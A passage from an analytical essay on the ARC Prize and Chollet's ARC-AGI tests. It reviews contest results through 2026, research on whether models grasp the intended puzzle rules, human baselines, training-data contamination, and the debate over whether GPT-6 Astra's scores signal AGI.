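| 2023 | ARC-AGI-1 | 33% | — | — |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 55.5% | 1,430 | 47 |
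| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | 1,455 | 90 |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | 8,466 across both contests | 708 across both contests |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% | as above | as above |

In the four years before the 2024 contest, the best score rose by only 13 points. The team MindsAI then used test-time training to go from 33% to 55.5% in five months. It kept its code private and so gave up the prize money, which went to the ARChitects for a 53.5% entry that also used test-time training. The ARChitects adapted their model to several puzzles at once in 2024 but trained separately for each puzzle in 2025, which fits Akyürek's finding that sharing weights lowers accuracy.

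On 4 December 2026 the foundation announced that four teams had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports the score and calls the award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, that prize would have gone to the top entry regardless of its score, because 2026 was the contest's last year.

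Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation but doesn't explain how Chen's system works, so it's unclear how much of the jump from 24% to 91% came from better adaptation, stronger base models, or more practice puzzles. Small models improved too. One with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, well above the 2025 winner's private score.

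Tufa Labs, which won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, had already won a preview contest in August 2025, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. Its preview program learned which actions changed the screen and tried those, completing 18 levels and scoring 12.58%.

For a milestone prize in June 2026, Tufa Labs entered a different kind of agent called The Duck. In it, a small open language model, Qwen 3.6, writes Python code to examine the board, runs it, makes a move and looks at the result. It can view the board as a picture or as raw numbers, and zoom in on parts of it. ARC Prize reports that hand-made tools made the agent worse, and that the team credited its gains to better base models and images. The third-placed entrant had built an elaborate system for comparing possible moves, but he got his best run with all of it switched off. In these entries, most of the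 adaptation came from the language model.

The paper track grew nearly eightfold in 2026. The number of teams rose almost sixfold, and the organizers awarded nearly $1 million in prizes, so many entrants may have entered because of the contest rather than Chollet's view of intelligence. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place among the papers with a system that records all of a model's observations and actions in a game and lets the model search that record with code.

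### Models that write down the rules

GPT-6 Astra did something similar to program synthesis without a contest team telling it to. ARC Prize examined the notes the model chose to carry from move to move and found a compact notation for each game. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists planned changes to two coloured mechanisms in order. Other notes recorded the position of each control or the player's location and direction. ARC Prize had seen other models use such notation, but found Astra's notes unusually precise.

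The notation was shorthand that couldn't be run as a program. In a separate test, Astra had a tool for running code and also wrote working programs. For a maze game, it started with a program to find routes, added one for combat and another to predict the movements of guards, and then wrote a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on screen. Those results reflect the model and its tools together, so they aren't comparable with the scores of human players, who had no such tools.

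Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this way of working explicit in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness, Schema, has a commercial model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against earlier moves and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, it scored 99% on the public games. This somewhat overstates its performance, because the team used the stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Still, official scores for leading models were below 10% at the time.

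These cases support Chollet's view that a system facing something new benefits from building an explicit model of it. They also count against a narrow reading of his claim about frozen weights, since Schema does not change the weights and the models adapt through text and code. Chollet's definition of test-time adaptation allows for that, but such a broad definition makes the theory harder to test. The foundation interprets a chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before answering, as a program in natural language. On that reading, almost any success by a reasoning model would confirm that program search works. The foundation's own example shows how loose the comparison is, since Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

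### How much of this began with Chollet?

The prize changed what some people worked on and published. Chollet and colleagues say that seven well-funded start-ups told them in 2024 that they had shifted priorities to ARC, and that several large companies had started internal projects. They don't name the companies, and as the organizers they have an interest in the prize appearing influential. Its effect on openness is easier to verify. The organizers credit the contest with the release of both the ARChitects' code and Akyürek's, and all the winning solutions from 2025 and 2026 are open source. MindsAI, however, refused to release its solution in 2024 despite the prize money.

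A few researchers also share Chollet's aims. Vakde calls learning from few examples the most important problem in AI and chose ARC as a good test of it. Guillermo Barbadillo, who writes as ironbar, spent the 2025 contest trying to combine search with learning from failed attempts because he believed that any system that solves ARC will probably need both. He came fifth with a score of 6.53%.

Both methods are older than the ARC Prize. Yu Sun and colleagues introduced test-time training for image recognition in September 2019, two months before Chollet published his definition of intelligence. Their network adapted to each new picture by training on rotated copies of it. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of MindsAI were already competing on Chollet's ARC puzzles when they applied the technique to them in 2023, the year before the prize began. Neural program synthesis goes back further. In DeepCoder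 (2016), Matej Balog and colleagues trained a network to predict from inputs and outputs which operations a program would need, so that a search could try those first. Chollet proposed this kind of guided search for ARC in 2019 and described it in detail in a 2020 talk. He deserves credit for promoting the idea and giving researchers a place to test it.

Reasoning models have a separate history. Researchers at Google showed in 2022 that language models solve more problems when prompted to work through intermediate steps. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good results, to train o1 to reason at length. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method in January 2025, with rewards mainly for correct answers in areas such as mathematics and programming. None of this work needed ARC, and OpenAI's use of ARC puzzles to train o3 doesn't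 mean that Chollet's ideas led it to build reasoning models.

Chollet is still pursuing his own approach. He and Knoop founded Ndea in January 2025 to develop AI that combines deep learning with program synthesis, and they hope it will learn as efficiently as people and invent new things. If Ndea's systems learned new skills from much less data than ordinary reasoning models need, and other labs then copied the design, that would be strong evidence that Chollet had changed how people build AI.

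Evidence from inside large companies could also strengthen his claim. Research plans or staff accounts might show that a lab adopted test-time search because of ARC or his 2019 paper, and would not otherwise have done so then. Tracing a method used in a commercial model back to a prize-winning one would also help. In January 2025, Chollet and colleagues predicted that every leading AI system would adopt program synthesis or related search methods within two years, and that test-time training would become popular from 2026. If both predictions came true, they would show that he had judged the field's direction well, but not that he had influenced it.

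## Do the tests measure intelligence, and what do they say about AGI?

Chollet designed ARC so that a solver has to work out a new rule for every puzzle. The score records only whether the final grid is right, so a model could do well without finding the rule he had in mind. Researchers have checked for this by asking models to explain their rules and to use them in other ways.

### Do models find the intended rule?

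In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler ARC-style puzzles grouped by concept, such as "inside and outside". Each model had to write down its rule along with its answer. The researchers then judged whether the rule matched what the puzzle's designers intended, fitted the demonstrations in an unintended way, or didn't fit them.

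In one puzzle, the correct rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a rule that sorts the shapes by size, breaks ties by the number that stands for each colour, and deletes the first two. This rule fitted the demonstrations by coincidence but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

OpenAI's o3 answered 76% of the tasks correctly when it received the grids as numbers and could run code, compared with 73% for people. But it gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of its correct answers, against about 7% for people. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the researchers could not classify roughly 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. People also saw coloured pictures, so they could not use the numbers for colours as a shortcut.

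In *PotARCin*, published in September 2026, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested whether models could reuse a rule. Take the toy puzzle from the previous section, where the solver reverses a row and turns blue cells red. A model that understands the rule should also be able to:

- write a program that applies it to any row
- judge which of five input-output pairs follow it
- make up a new pair that follows it
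- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output, such as R · ·, to a possible input, · · B

The researchers ran five models on the 400 public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and on P-ARC, 50 new puzzles they made. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved in the usual way and the percentage on which it passed all five extra tasks.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1, usual test | ARC-AGI-1, all five | P-ARC, usual test | P-ARC, all five |
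|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 45 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 64 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 31 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 24 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 17 | 2 |

Part of the drop occurs because passing all five tasks is harder than passing one. GPT-5.4 passed each extra task on 74% to 85% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. If its failures had been unrelated, it would have passed all five on only 34% of the puzzles, but it did so on 46.6%.

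The mistakes that models made after writing a correct program are more revealing. On ARC-AGI-1, the five models together gave an invalid new example in 16% of these cases and failed to work backwards in 10%. On P-ARC, the rates were 40% and 30%, but from only 128 cases. A program counted as correct if it passed the puzzle's own examples, so a few may have been subtly wrong.

These results show that a correct grid is weak evidence that the model has a rule it can use flexibly. The researchers never gave the five extra tasks to people, so the results don't show that people would do much better. The researchers also ran the models at low reasoning effort. Claude's score for passing all five tasks fell from 37.6% to 21.8% when it had no thinking budget, so a larger budget might have raised the scores.

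Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) checked for consistency more simply in *ConceptARC at Scale*, by generating 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each instead of the usual one to three. The best of the openly available models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the individual grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model had an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right, it would solve all ten on only about 1% of the puzzles. The models therefore seem to have had a reliable rule for some puzzles and an unreliable one for many others.

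The researchers also found that the models' internal representations were similar for puzzles that involve the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, even when the puzzles' rules were quite different. This counts against the view that models only match surface patterns. But the representations did not group puzzles mainly by the broader concepts their designers had in mind, such as "inside and outside".

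### Is the difficulty in seeing or in reasoning?

People see ARC puzzles as pictures and would find them much harder as rows of digits. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that models often fail because they misread the picture, not because they reason badly.

They tested this by splitting the work into two stages. A model first described each image in words, without seeing the others, so that the descriptions could not give away the rule. It then tried to solve the puzzle using the descriptions. On Mini-ARC, a set of small ARC-like puzzles, this raised GPT-4o's score from 8% to 20%. The researchers also read samples of the models' reasoning and traced about 80% of the failures to mistakes in perception.

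Even after the change, GPT-4o still failed four-fifths of the Mini-ARC puzzles, and many of the remaining errors came from poor descriptions. The study also used old models and image inputs, whereas ARC Prize normally gives models the grids as text, so its findings can't explain most official ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 scores. Beger and colleagues found a similar effect in 2025. When given images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the tasks but produced the right grid for only 29%. Scores can underestimate a model's reasoning when the puzzles are images and overestimate it when they are text.

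Hu and colleagues, who treated ARC as a vision problem, offer less direct evidence. They showed that their image model did well on the puzzles because they built in assumptions that suit pictures, such as that an object stays the same when it moves. They did not study why language models fail.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) objects more broadly that ARC tests visual and spatial abstraction, while serious reasoning, such as scientists do, almost always involves stating hypotheses and evidence in language. It suggests that Chollet may have made the test unfair to language models by leaving language out to be fair to people. He could reply that he left it out because language carries a great deal of learned knowledge, which he wanted to exclude. That justifies the design of the puzzles, but it doesn't make a score on them a measure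 of reasoning in general.

### How well do people do?

ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of its puzzles. This is true of groups, but the average person does much worse.

For *H-ARC* (2024), LeGris, Vong and colleagues recruited 1,729 people online to try the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Given three attempts at each puzzle, participants scored an average of 76.2% on the training puzzles and 64.2% on the harder evaluation puzzles. Yet 790 of the 800 puzzles were solved by at least one of the roughly ten people who tried each.

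For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues paid 407 people to try candidate puzzles in person. They kept a puzzle in the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it, so the 100% figure partly reflects this selection. On the puzzles they kept, people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted. A group can do much better than one person. If each person independently solved 66% of the grids, two people would solve 88% between them, and five would solve more than 99%.

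The group result shows that people can solve the puzzles without special training. Chollet and colleagues also found no clear link between people's scores and their experience of programming, mathematics or puzzles, which supports their claim that ARC-AGI-2 doesn't depend on specialist knowledge. But the average human score is a better measure of whether AI has reached the level of an ordinary person, and GPT-5.6 scored well above it, at 92.5%.

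Even when scores are compared fairly, equal scores do not imply equal intelligence. With two attempts, people averaged 60.2% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, and Hu and colleagues' image models reached 60.4%. Those models can only solve ARC puzzles, and they trained on about 400,000 examples. By Chollet's definition, that experience makes them far less intelligent than a person who gets the same score after a short tutorial.

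### How a secret test can be overfitted

A model overfits when it learns its training examples too closely and then does badly on anything different. Developers usually guard against this by keeping the test questions secret. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet and colleagues explain why secrecy is no longer enough for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

The secret puzzles have the same format as the public ones and use similar kinds of rules, so a model trained on huge numbers of public and synthetic puzzles can learn which kinds of rules to expect. To solve a secret puzzle, it may only have to select and combine familiar ideas that a newcomer would have to discover. In Chollet's terms, the model has gained experience and the generalization difficulty has fallen, but the score doesn't reflect either change.

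The foundation found evidence of such training when it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the colours ARC assigns to those digits. The model's training data almost certainly included a lot of ARC material. The foundation could not tell whether Google had included the material on purpose, or how much it had raised the score.

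Beger and colleagues roughly tested the effect on another model, GPT-5.2, by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&" in otherwise unchanged puzzles. Its average score fell from 79% to 65% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The scores probably fell because the model was familiar with the usual code, although digits may also be easier for models to process than punctuation. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in the unfamiliar code, so knowing the usual code can't explain its whole score.

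### Rival definitions of AGI

Even a perfect test of learning ability would settle whether a system is AGI only for people who define AGI by learning ability. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorts the main definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement and concludes that they measure different quantities.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The definition does not consider how a system gained its abilities. A system that developers had trained separately for every job could therefore qualify, even though Chollet's formula would give it a very low score. OpenAI's definition would also exclude a system that was very good at learning but had not yet learned any job, which would score well on Chollet's formula.

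Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. It placed the language models of the time on the lowest level, "Emerging AGI". The framework treats the ability to learn new skills as important for generality, which is close to Chollet's view. However, its source for the idea of AGI as an ability to learn tasks is the researcher Murray Shanahan.

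Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a third approach in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They define AGI as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking, and score models on ten abilities, each worth 10%. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological model that grew partly out of Cattell's work on fluid and crystallized intelligence. Chollet drew on Cattell too, so the overlap is not evidence that they borrowed from him. They place Chollet's ARC test under one of the ten abilities, on-the-spot reasoning, but reject his view that efficient learning is the whole of intelligence.

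Aguilera Briones applied the rival definitions to the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Some of that evidence is already out of date. He cites a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, but the winning entry in 2026 scored 91%. He also recommends asking who wrote a definition, who benefits from it and who certifies the results. Those questions apply to everyone in this debate, including OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in announcing AGI, and Chollet's foundation, which writes the tests, runs them and decides when to replace them.

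Critics can also object that ARC measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. The best reply is that the foundation changes the class. GPT-5.6 did far worse on the games than on the grid puzzles, so the new format revealed a weakness that the old one had missed, even if the test software explains part of the gap. This only partly answers the objection, because it implies that the earlier scores were weaker evidence of general ability than many people had assumed, and because the games are still small, abstract and visual.

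### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

These disagreements became acute in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the "AGI era". TNW reported that OpenAI had declared the new era because of Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a score that depended on the choice of harness.

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and a sudden jump in what leading models can do, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It pointed out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. OpenAI's launch post quoted only praise from the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, who called Astra's performance a "meaningful step change". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, similarly wrote in "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra" that the result was impressive but did not prove that AGI had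 arrived.

The 99.9% score doesn't establish AGI under any of the definitions above. The games have no economic value, so the score is little evidence that Astra meets OpenAI's criterion. They cover a small part of the cognitive tasks that Google DeepMind and Hendrycks consider. The foundation's own definition covers every skill a person can learn, and the 135 games test very few of those. OpenAI could still argue that Astra is AGI, but it would have to base that argument on abilities that ARC doesn't test.

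The result challenged Chollet's expectations. In January 2026, he and his colleagues wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* that machines able to adapt very efficiently and produce paradigm-shifting innovations remained "firmly within the realm of science fiction". Eight months later, Astra was learning unfamiliar games more efficiently than the median human player. The games don't test innovation, so the result doesn't refute the whole statement, but efficient adaptation arrived sooner than the wording suggested. Chollet reportedly moved his AGI forecast closer after the result, a reasonable response to the kind of evidence he had asked for.

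### When nobody can write a harder test

In December 2024, Chollet proposed treating AGI as having arrived once it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. This criterion doesn't rely on any single test, and critics can show that a gap remains by producing one good set of such tasks.

The criterion doesn't count priors or experience, so a system could meet it after absorbing vast amounts of training data, even though that data would count against it under Chollet's 2019 definition. The criterion also depends on someone deciding what "easy" means. People got fewer than half of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles right on their first attempt, so by most standards those puzzles would not be easy. Even if the foundation's designers ran out of ideas, other people might still have some.

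People could still make such tasks for the models of early 2026. A small team was enough to make the P-ARC puzzles. Colleagues usually solved them in one or two guesses, while the best model tested solved 64%. That model came out in February 2026, well before Astra, so the result doesn't show whether the puzzles would still be hard for the newest models.

Some critics accuse the foundation of moving the goalposts, since it releases a new test whenever AI masters the old one. The foundation replies that each version measures the remaining gap between AI and people, so the test has to change as the gap does. In the case of Astra, its record supports this defence. The foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove AGI, and Chollet had suggested interactive tests as early as 2019.

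The charge is stronger against how the foundation presents its tests. It put "AGI" in their name and promoted its contests as a route to AGI, which encouraged people to treat a high score as a sign that AGI had been reached. If even a perfect score never counts as proof of AGI, ARC can only show that a system falls short of it. The foundation could answer its critics by saying in advance which results, on which range of tests, would persuade it that a system had reached AGI.

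The next version of the test, ARC-AGI-4, may no longer fit Chollet's criterion of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize says it is exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable and then uses the new ability to improve itself further. A test of either would measure something important, but ordinary people don't find innovation easy, and they can't redesign their own brains.
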